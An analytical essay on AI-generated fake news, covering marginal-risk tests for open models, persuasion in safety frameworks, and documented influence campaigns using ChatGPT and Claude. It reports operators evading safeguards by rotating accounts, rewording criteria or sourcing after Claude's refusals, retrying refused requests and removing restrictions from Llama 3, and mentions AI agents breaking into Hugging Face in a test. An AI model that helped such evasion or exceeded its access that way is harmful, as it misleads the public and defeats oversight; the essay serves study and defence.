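A model that can write fake news does not necessarily make fake news worse, because people could already write it. Kapoor and colleagues therefore proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the harm they add to what people could do without them. Their test has six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
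2. Find out how much of this harm already occurs without open models.
3. Find out how well existing defences work.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could improve the defences.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

They applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found only one complete, on sexual images of children. Musser's 2023 study of disinformation, one of the seven, clearly identified the threat and showed that language models made propaganda cheaper to write. But it did not examine how well existing defences worked, whether propagandists wanted more text than they already had, or how much it cost to distribute propaganda.

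The test can be applied to a small political group that wants to run a network of fake local news sites. The group could already have hired writers. A model would let it produce articles faster and for less money, but probably wouldn't make them much more persuasive, because GPT-3's articles were about as persuasive as the human-written originals in the survey experiment on propaganda.

How much this matters depends on the share of the group's budget that goes on writing. If the model makes writing free, a group that spent 20% of its budget on writing can run a campaign 25% larger for the same money, and one that spent 80% can run a campaign five times as large. Kapoor and colleagues thought that distribution, such as maintaining accounts and avoiding moderators, probably costs propagandists more than writing does. That seems likely for a campaign on social media, where a post may take a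 minute to write and an account takes weeks to build up. A website that needs fifty new articles a day to look real would save more.

How much a new open-weight model helps a group that wants to spread fake news depends on what the group could use instead. It saves the group a lot of work if the alternative is no language model. It saves less if the group could use a hosted model, because many hosted models also write false stories. The more important difference from a hosted model is that the developer can't see what the group does with a downloaded one. If open-weight models of similar quality are already in circulation, another adds almost nothing.

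Some existing defences don't depend on how the group got its text. Social media companies can look for accounts that behave alike, and many readers distrust websites they have never heard of. Detectors are less reliable on text from new models, though early samples from the developer would help.

The test suggests that another ordinary open-weight model adds little fake-news risk. This conclusion is weaker for a model that is much better than its predecessors, or the first to write well in a language that other models handle badly. It also rests partly on a lack of evidence, because nobody has measured how much of the fake news in circulation depends on open weights, and people who run models on their own computers leave few traces.

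The test can count against openness. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open image models add considerable risk of fake sexual images, because users can fine-tune them to depict a particular person and then share the fine-tuned models with people who have no technical skill. Some of the 25 researchers work for organisations that publish open models, including Meta and EleutherAI, but the group applied the test evenly. They acknowledged that the test leaves out the benefits of a release and any unforeseen dangers.

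A comparison made on the release date is also limited because it describes the model at one moment. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that people can fine-tune a model after its release and weaken its protections, so the comparison doesn't establish how much harm will follow. The paper recommends fixed triggers for evaluating a model again. Re-evaluation would help people prepare, but by then the developer could not withdraw the model.

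### Attackers, defenders and many small steps

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. They thought AI researchers had borrowed their answer from computer security without checking that it applied. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, favoured publishing language models but changed his reason. At first he thought such models weren't dangerous, so he criticised OpenAI for withholding GPT-2. When his own team published one, he said such models were dangerous and researchers needed access to them to guard against misuse.

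Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because the software's maker can usually send every user a fix within weeks. Other weaknesses are much harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher explained how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key and its lock, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI often exploits social habits, which are also hard to change. People trust text that looks like journalism because this usually serves them well. If they stopped, they would reject many true stories too.

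Shevlane and Dafoe estimated a publication's effect on attackers by looking for people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use it but could not have produced the same thing themselves. Published weights greatly help a propagandist with a modest budget but add little to what a government with its own AI researchers can already do. Better software for running models has brought less skilled people into the zone since 2019.

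Large platforms such as Facebook, which are among the defenders against fake news, employ many AI researchers and could make most of the discoveries themselves. Published detectors also help forgers, who can run ten articles through a detector and publish the one that passes. The team that built Grover found that articles its detector had missed were harder to detect later, unless the detector received many new examples.

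Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant share of AI cases. They left out the other benefits of publication, such as faster science, so they weren't arguing that researchers should keep all such work secret. For fake news, their argument was strongest when few people had a capable model. Once many people have one, another release helps attackers little but still benefits smaller defenders, such as independent researchers, who can study it.

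Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected the common excuse for publishing that someone else will soon do the same. They thought developers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. Suppose five companies are about to release equivalent models. Each can truthfully say that its own release makes no difference, because the other four will go ahead. All five then publish, and forgers get a capable model for which no company feels responsible.

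This is a weakness of the marginal-risk test, because a long series of small increases in risk can pass it without anyone considering the total. But one company can't make the other four companies withhold their models. If it alone withholds its model, its honest users lose access and forgers use a competitor's. The marginal-risk test is therefore better for predicting the effect of one company's decision, while the question about the whole field is better for writing a law or an industry agreement. In both cases, the first release at a new level of ability deserves the most scrutiny, because no equivalent is available yet.

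### Persuasion in safety frameworks

Large developers now publish safety frameworks that state in advance which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's first version, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons of mass destruction and a model's ability to act by itself.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list. Its recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that category (Axios, *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, 2025). *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, Fortune, 2025) reports that under the old rules the company had said it would not release a model above medium risk. If a new model had scored one level higher, OpenAI would therefore have had to reduce its persuasion risk or hold the model back.

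OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits tracked risks to those that meet five criteria. The relevant ability must be measurable, and the harm must be plausible, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet the criteria, but did not say which ones it failed. It also said that many of persuasion's dangers needed solutions from society as a whole.

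Fake news does seem to fail at least two of the definition's criteria. People could spread it long before language models, and a single campaign is unlikely to kill thousands. But the definition excludes some outcomes that most people would consider extremely serious. If propaganda changed the result of a national election, there might be no deaths and no agreed estimate of the cost.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, through its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations.

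Several critics told Fortune that this was a mistake. Oren Etzioni, who had founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, thought it was wrong to downgrade deception when models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said that persuasion could be especially dangerous to children and to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving risks a lower priority just as their models came closer to posing them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a research category, which is for risks that need more study before OpenAI can track them.

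An AI safety researcher at another organisation, who spoke to Fortune anonymously, defended the decision. He said it was reasonable to handle persuasion through terms of service because it was hard to test before release and less clearly harmful than helping someone build a weapon.

He was right that testing is difficult. As the experiment on basic income showed, one open conversation with a chatbot can change opinions far more than weeks of ordinary use. A company that based its release decisions on such conversations could hold back a model that would have little effect in practice. Persuasion also has honest uses, such as talking people out of conspiracy theories.

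But OpenAI could have dropped the threshold and kept the tests. Its comparison of GPT-4o's political articles with professional work gave outsiders information they could not easily have obtained themselves. Its alternative safeguards also depend on OpenAI hosting the model. In August 2025 it published the weights of two models, gpt-oss, and it can't investigate how people use them on their own computers.

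Other institutions have moved in the opposite direction. Members of the European Parliament had complained that a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI made testing for disinformation voluntary. The final code, published in July 2025, named harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories developing the most capable models must assess, and OpenAI signed it. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September. Both documents address large-scale or high-stakes manipulation, so neither would necessarily lead a developer to restrict a model that merely writes convincing fake articles.

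OpenAI's 2025 framework also includes a version of the marginal risk argument. If another company releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its requirements for that kind of danger. It must first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, saw the framework as part of a "race to the bottom".

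The conditions make such a race less likely but don't rule it out. If one company's safeguards rate 4 out of 10 and OpenAI lowers its own from 8 to 5, a third company may decide that 5 is the industry standard. The clause doesn't apply to fake news, since OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion, but the reasoning is the same as when a developer publishes because somebody else already has.

### What developers restrict in 2026

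Developers now restrict models mainly because they could help hackers or people trying to make biological weapons. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, had reached the "critical" level for hacking. OpenAI had come to this conclusion the day before.

By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level.

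OpenAI's 2025 framework had not fully prepared it for Astra. The framework required the company to halt development of a critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in mid-August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), and its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for the extra precautions: Astra's abilities and an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI has since released Astra with stronger safeguards.

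Anthropic handles the same problem by offering one underlying model under two names and two sets of terms, as described in its announcement of 9 November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is generally available. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

This is close to what Shevlane proposed, since what the model will do depends on who the user is. Neither set of safeguards is aimed at fake news. Anthropic's models refuse to write a lot of propaganda, but that comes from their ordinary training, which applies to all users. In 2019, OpenAI withheld a much weaker model from nearly everyone, partly because it could write misleading articles.

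The change happened partly because hacking and biological weapons can cause more sudden and severe harm than fake news. Restricted access is also better suited to these risks, because relatively few organisations need a model to find security flaws or work with dangerous viruses, and a developer can check that an applicant is a real hospital or security company. Millions of people need help with writing, and checking their identities would not show which of them intended to publish something false.

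## Deliberate use since release: fake outlets, invented reporters and influence campaigns

People who use language models to make fake news mostly want to earn money from advertising or to spread a political message. The political campaigns that used ChatGPT and Claude are the best documented, because OpenAI and Anthropic can review what a suspicious account asked for. Commercial sites are usually discovered when a journalist notices that one of their reporters doesn't exist.

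### News sites run for advertising

Brown Brothers Media, a company run by three Australian brothers, bought established online publications and filled them with AI-written articles. In *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, an investigation for the technology site Futurism, Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) counted many thousands of articles a month. Former insiders told them the company had fired a large share of its writers when it adopted AI. In 2025 the company said its sites had passed 50 million page views a month, a figure outsiders can't easily verify.

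The articles appeared under more than 50 author names, many with made-up qualifications, according to *The Rise of AI-Generated ‘News’ and Fake Journalists*, a survey of such cases by GIJN, an international network of investigative journalists. After Futurism asked for comment, the company deleted dozens of the author profiles and later admitted that the bylines "did not identify real people". GIJN reported that the company kept publishing under "editorial team" bylines or real people's names, faster than those people could have written.

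Most of the company's traffic seemed to come from Google. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) reported in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* that its publications, such as Space Daily and Silicon Canals, often appeared at the top of Google News' "For You" tab. Google offered only a generic comment during the investigation and seemed to act after Futurism published its findings. By 30 September the company had stopped publishing, at least for now. A business like this depends heavily on its source of readers, and Google is probably harder for it to replace than its language model.

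Jean-Marc Manach, a French journalist, has found more than 15,000 French-language news sites that use AI to produce their articles. He began in early 2024, when Google Alerts, which emails users new search results, led him to unfamiliar news sites whose journalists turned out not to exist. Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reported that the sites translated articles from outlets such as Politico and Euronews or paraphrased the work of real reporters. Fewer than 300 operators run most of the sites. If "most" means more than half, each operator runs at least 25 on average.

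NewsGuard, which rates news sites, uses a stricter definition and has a much lower count. It lists a site only if AI produces a substantial part of the content, there is strong evidence that nobody reviews it properly, an ordinary reader could assume that people wrote it, and the site doesn't clearly disclose its use of AI. NewsGuard had found 49 such sites across all languages in May 2023 and 1,271 by May 2025. Its count differs from Manach's because the two used different rules, did different amounts of searching and counted on different dates.

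Neither count measures readers, and a site can qualify without publishing anything false.

### When a model is cheaper than a writer

A language model saves a forger money when:

(cost of generating a draft + cost of checking it) ÷ share of drafts that are usable < cost of a human-written article

The division accounts for unusable drafts. If one draft in four is usable, the forger has to generate and check four drafts, on average, to get one article.

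Suppose that a draft costs $0.05 to generate and $2 to check, and that a freelance writer charges $20. These prices are invented. The model then saves money if more than 10.25% of its drafts are usable ($2.05 ÷ $20):

| Usable drafts | Cost per usable article | Saving compared with a $20 writer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $41.00 | None |
| 10.25% | $20.00 | None |
| 25% | $8.20 | 59% |
| 50% | $4.10 | 80% |
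| 90% | $2.28 | 89% |

Checking drafts accounts for nearly all of the cost. Generating an article costs five cents, which is all a forger pays if they skip the checking. Cheaper models hardly help a forger who reads every draft, because even free generation would only lower the necessary share from 10.25% to 10%.

That changes which articles are worth publishing. If advertising brings in $5 per thousand page views, a site needs 4,000 views to recover the cost of a $20 article, 456 views for one that costs $2.28, and 10 views for one that nobody checked. An ad-funded site can therefore profit from articles that almost nobody reads, if hosting and promotion are cheap. Skipping the check also explains some embarrassing mistakes. CopyCop, a Russian-linked network of imitation news sites, has published articles and headlines that still contained instructions to the AI, according to *Cheap Tricks*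 (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report for Graphika, which investigates online influence campaigns.

Refusals raise these costs less than one might expect, because a forger can recognise one in a second. If a model declines nine requests out of ten but eventually complies when asked again, the nine failed attempts add $0.45 to the cost of an article. Refusals are expensive for the forger only if they are consistent, and even then the forger can try another model.

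Musser estimated in 2023 that a language model would save a propagandist money if about a quarter of its output was usable, and that a highly reliable one could cut the cost of writing by up to 70%. The one-quarter threshold mattered when models often wrote nonsense, but current models easily exceed it on ordinary news subjects. His other main finding is more relevant now: monitoring a hosted model adds little to a propagandist's costs if a good open-weight model is available.

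### Campaigns with their own outlets

Propagandists need the right people to see their articles, but don't usually need the articles to earn money. OpenAI and Anthropic use the Breakout Scale, a six-point scale published by the Brookings Institution, to rate how far a campaign has spread. Category 1 means activity on one platform with little sign that real people passed it on, and Category 2 means the same on several platforms. Category 3 means there is some sign of a real audience. The higher categories are for campaigns that reach the mainstream, for example by getting into established media or forcing officials to respond.

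In May 2024, OpenAI published its first five cases of influence operations that used its models. None rated above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which measures an operation's impact from 1 to 6. One involved Stoic, an Israeli political marketing company whose Instagram accounts had about 2,000 followers in total.

Later that year OpenAI banned the accounts behind Storm-2035, an Iranian operation that came close to what people had feared from GPT-2. Its operators used ChatGPT to write articles of 700 to 900 words, mainly about American politics, according to OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024). They published them on five websites, some posing as progressive and others as conservative. OpenAI saw no evidence that people shared the articles widely. After Microsoft exposed some of the sites, one operator asked ChatGPT for an article arguing that the exposure proved Iran's cyber operations had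 more impact than Russia's or China's.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* put Storm-2035 at the low end of Category 2 on the Breakout Scale, which rates the impact of influence operations from 1 (lowest) to 6 (highest). The operation returned in 2025 with posts on X that typically got between 150 and 350 views and no likes, shares or comments. OpenAI (2025) rated that activity Category 1.

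Stop News, a Russian operation that was apparently the work of a marketing company, ran websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain. It too came back after a ban. In 2025 it was using ChatGPT to write articles as well as scripts for short videos, which an AI-generated newsreader presented in French. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that the main African brand had 172 followers on X and that none of its posts had more than four retweets. Its YouTube videos averaged about 5,100 views, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared or cited them.

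In 2024 OpenAI placed Stop News in Category 3, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add material to those sites without their owners' knowledge. OpenAI lowered Stop News to Category 2.

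Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes the largest network of fake outlets among these cases, about 70 news sites that Anthropic traced to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The operators used Claude to write new articles and to rewrite real ones with a political slant. They sometimes slanted the same story in opposite directions for different audiences, or added politics to a story that had none. They published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Each site had its own invented journalists and X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts left comments.

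The sites' coordination became apparent on 11 September 2025, when they published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Their coverage usually supported the Congolese government. Anthropic thought one or more paying customers might have an interest in that conflict, but it couldn't identify them and found no evidence that any government directed the network. Few real people engaged with the articles, and Anthropic rated the network 2.

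The work now takes little labour. In a much smaller operation, one person in Bangladesh's rural north connected a program called "fake_news_3.py" to Claude. Each run produced 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. The operator made at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories in about 100 runs, and rotated through 29 accounts to avoid limits and detection. The stories promoted the Awami League, the party that lost power in the 2024 uprising, and accused its opponents of being foreign agents. They were meant for livestreams aimed at villagers who could not read well, and the operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake."

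Anthropic placed that operation in Category 3 because matching videos appeared on several platforms, though it found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond those channels' audiences. OpenAI would probably have put it in Category 2, so ratings from different companies are only roughly comparable.

### The Burke Institute

Some propagandists use a language model for everything except writing articles. In August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of accounts that were promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) traced the accounts to Russia. The operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts and replies, and told it to remove any sign that they were Russian.

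OpenAI examined 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The operators took one article on migration, by Kate Hooper and two colleagues at the Migration Policy Institute, and attributed it to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science. Other text seemed to be a literal translation from a Slavic language. An article on Germany's former "traffic-light" coalition, named after the colours of its three parties, called it the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light.

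The site listed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts, along with scholars who had died before it was founded. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*) that she had no connection with the institute. The institute rejected the claim that it wasn't a legitimate think tank, but it changed the byline on the migration article to Hooper.

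Copying makes sense under the cost formula because a stolen article costs almost nothing and an expert has already checked it. The operators wanted the site to look scholarly, and real scholarship did that better than a model's imitation would have. They could then add their own material, including an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. Comparing a language model only with a paid writer therefore overstates how much the model saves. A model is more useful when the forger wants a particular slant or wants to keep search engines from recognising the text as a duplicate.

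OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of Category 3. Its ordinary posts had few views, but several Telegram channels linked to it had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each.

### Getting into real outlets

A forger who sells a story to an existing publication doesn't have to find readers, and may get a fee. In 2025 Wired and Business Insider removed articles by "Margaux Blanchard", apparently an invented freelancer whose work came from AI. The editor of another magazine, Dispatch, had become suspicious of her pitch about Gravemont, supposedly a former mining town in Colorado, because he could find no evidence that it existed. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name. The stories had no obvious political purpose, so money is the most likely motive.

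An Iranian campaign used the same method for politics. Ervin B. Hoskins, an invented columnist, wrote in the Port St. Joe Star, a small Florida weekly, about what the war with Iran would cost Americans. He was one of seven invented authors behind almost 100 published articles, according to Mina (2026), in *Iran's Borrowed Faces*. OpenAI named the campaign "Bogus Bylines" in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026.

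Sources differ on how many outlets published the articles. Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the number at "roughly a dozen". Sizov's *Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a Washington Post report, gives at least 20. Syndicated copies may explain the difference.

It is also unclear how much of the text ChatGPT wrote. Sizov describes the articles as the chatbot's work, while CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* (2026) describes ChatGPT as editing and pitching them. In either case, the operators asked it, in Persian, to adapt an English draft to a particular outlet's submission rules and to write an email to the editor, which an Iranian propagandist would once have struggled to do in fluent English.

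David Adlerstein, the Star's publisher, said the column came from PeaceVoice, a small left-leaning organisation in Oregon that had been sending him articles for years. He rarely used them, because his readers live in a very Republican part of Florida, but he found this one thoughtful and not a harsh attack on Donald Trump. Since he knew PeaceVoice, he saw no need to check who Hoskins was. PeaceVoice already banned AI-written work and has since tightened its rules.

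Middle East Monitor, a pro-Palestinian site, also published at least 21 articles under the false names. At Daily Kos, an American political site, the Hoskins pieces appeared in a section where members publish without prior review. The site's founder, Markos Moulitsas, worried about the effect on trust, because members already accused each other of being bots whenever they disagreed.

Fact-checking might not have exposed Hoskins, because his columns were opinion and plenty of real Americans opposed the war for similar reasons. The lie was about who was writing and on whose behalf. An editor could have caught it with a video call of a few minutes, but even that is hard to fit in at a paper with hardly any staff.

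Johnson reports that OpenAI rated the Iranian campaign 4, although many of the articles drew few comments or reactions on social media. OpenAI gave a 5 to Dark Clark, a Russian campaign described in the same report. Dark Clark ran a supposed think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, under an AI-generated leader called Mia Clark. The center's local employees produced most of its original content and apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT partly for management, including reports on pay, hiring and dismissals.

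Dark Clark's most successful fakes were recordings and videos. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, it released a fake recording in which an employee of the state water company said that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny it. In another fake, the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulted Ecuadorians. These cases suggest that fake news articles are no longer the most effective kind of forgery, if they ever were, since a recording seems to offer direct evidence of what an article can only report.

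In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had reportedly founded. Anthropic rated the operation 4 because the station broadcast the material every day. The operator also had Claude score the staff's articles and recommend whom to fire. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was political, he gave the criteria neutral names and continued. Claude refused to name real people as militants in a piece designed to provoke action by the security forces, and the operator then attributed the claims to anonymous sources.

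Anthropic found that the text reached the most real people when state media distributed it. Staff and contractors for the Russian outlets RT, Sputnik and RIA Novosti used Claude to translate, rewrite and shorten stories, and at least some of Claude's text went on air. In a case linked to Russian state media, a user told Claude to remove its warnings that claims were unverified and to present every claim as confirmed. These organisations already had readers and viewers, so Claude mainly let one employee do the work of several.

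### Whether more supply matters

In 2023 the researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They pointed out that the internet already contained far more misinformation than people read, and that a small group who went looking for it read most of it. They argued that producing more would not increase demand, and that better writing would make little difference because forgers could already write convincingly when they wanted to.

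Other researchers expected more change. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), by researchers from Georgetown University, OpenAI and Stanford, predicted that more people would run influence campaigns, that the campaigns would grow, and that their messages would become more persuasive and harder to detect.

The prediction about quantity was right. The best before-and-after evidence is *Generative propaganda*, a study by Wack and colleagues of the propaganda site DC Weekly. After the site started using a language model, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and the articles were not significantly less persuasive. The study followed a single site, which might have expanded anyway, so it can't prove that the model caused all of the growth. It also doesn't show that more people read the site.

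Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found the same pattern across a larger set of campaigns. AI had made the campaigns faster and bigger, but the results were often crude, with bad grammar and generic websites. Publicly available figures showed little engagement from real people. CopyCop alone set up more than 200 websites in 2025. Its posts drew minimal engagement, although VIGINUM considered the operation highly visible. After monitoring its own platforms through the 2024 elections, Meta concluded that AI's impact there had been "modest and limited in scope".

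The ratings broadly support Simon and his colleagues' view that getting an audience is harder than writing:

| Campaign | Where its material appeared | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-2035, 2025 | X | 1 |
| Storm-2035, 2024 | Five websites of its own, X, Instagram | 2, low end |
| Stop News, 2025 | Its own websites, X, YouTube, TikTok | 2 |
| LKM's network | About 70 websites of its own, X | 2 |
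| Burke Institute | Its own website, social media, Telegram | 3, low end |
| Radio Lengo Songo | An existing radio station, Telegram, local news sites | 4 |
| Bogus Bylines | Existing news and opinion sites | 4 |
| Dark Clark | Social media, then Latin American news coverage | 5 |

Campaigns that reached an existing audience did better than those that had to attract their own readers. The scale partly guarantees this result, because getting into established media is one way to earn a high rating. A column in a weekly that serves a county of 15,000 people can rate higher than a video with 63,300 views, the most that any Stop News video on TikTok received. The scale also doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind, so the Iranian articles could have persuaded hardly anybody despite OpenAI's rating of 4.

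The Iranian case still weakens the argument that supply doesn't matter, because cheap writing can help a forger get distribution. If editors accept one submission in twenty, a campaign has to write 2,000 articles to place 100, unless it offers the same article several times. Those 2,000 articles would cost $40,000 at $20 each, but $4,100 at $2.05 each. A campaign can also tailor each article to one editor, as the Iranian operators did. Small outlets that need free material and can't afford to check contributors are the most exposed.

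The ease of producing articles also matters when software chooses what people see, because a search engine will index as many articles as a publisher can produce, even if that is more than anyone could read. Brown Brothers Media published many slight variations on the same story to give Google more chances to recommend one of them.

Some fake news may be meant for other language models rather than people. The Pravda network, a group of nearly 300 pro-Kremlin sites, published 6.3 million articles repeating 115 false claims in 2025, according to NewsGuard. That is about 55,000 articles per claim, far more than any person would look at, but the volume makes it more likely that a chatbot searching the web will find the claim and repeat it. The tactic doesn't always work. In seven audits after Claude gained web search in March 2025, NewsGuard found only two instances of it citing a Pravda site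 to support a falsehood.

There is much less evidence about how these campaigns affect votes and opinions than about what they produce. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, several Russian operations attacked President Maia Sandu and her party. The security company Recorded Future (2025) saw limited evidence that they had meaningfully influenced voters. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, concluded that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains in question.

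### What investigators cannot see

OpenAI and Anthropic can see little beyond what people ask their own models. Stop News made its videos with another company's tools, which OpenAI could not identify. OpenAI could say that its own models had not written the Burke Institute's articles, but it couldn't rule out that another model had. Social media companies can see how a post spreads but not how it was written.

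A developer can't always recognise abuse, even on its own servers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or part of a campaign. Asking a model to polish an opinion column, as the Iranian operators did, is another example.

With open-weight models, the developer has no requests to examine. Recorded Future concluded in 2025 that the CopyCop network had switched to running its own versions of Meta's Llama 3, with the restrictions removed. This is one of the few public cases in which researchers have identified an open-weight model being used for fake news. There could be many more or hardly any, because investigators generally have to rely on mistakes in the published text or on shared web hosting.

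Investigators who rely on mistakes are more likely to find large and careless operations. Suppose a forger leaves an AI instruction in one article in a thousand. A network with 8,913 articles would contain about nine such mistakes, and somebody would probably notice one, while a site with 100 articles would have only about a 10% chance of containing any. The poor quality that Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found may therefore be typical only of the campaigns that get caught.

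The low audience figures have a similar bias. Anthropic noted that it can catch operators while they are still preparing a campaign, and that in several cases it intervened before they had built an audience. Some of those campaigns would have failed anyway, but others might have grown. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and publishing them makes the companies look vigilant. But a campaign that reached millions of people would be hard to hide, since journalists, rival politicians and platforms would have reasons to investigate it. Small campaigns aimed at a single town or editor could easily go unnoticed.
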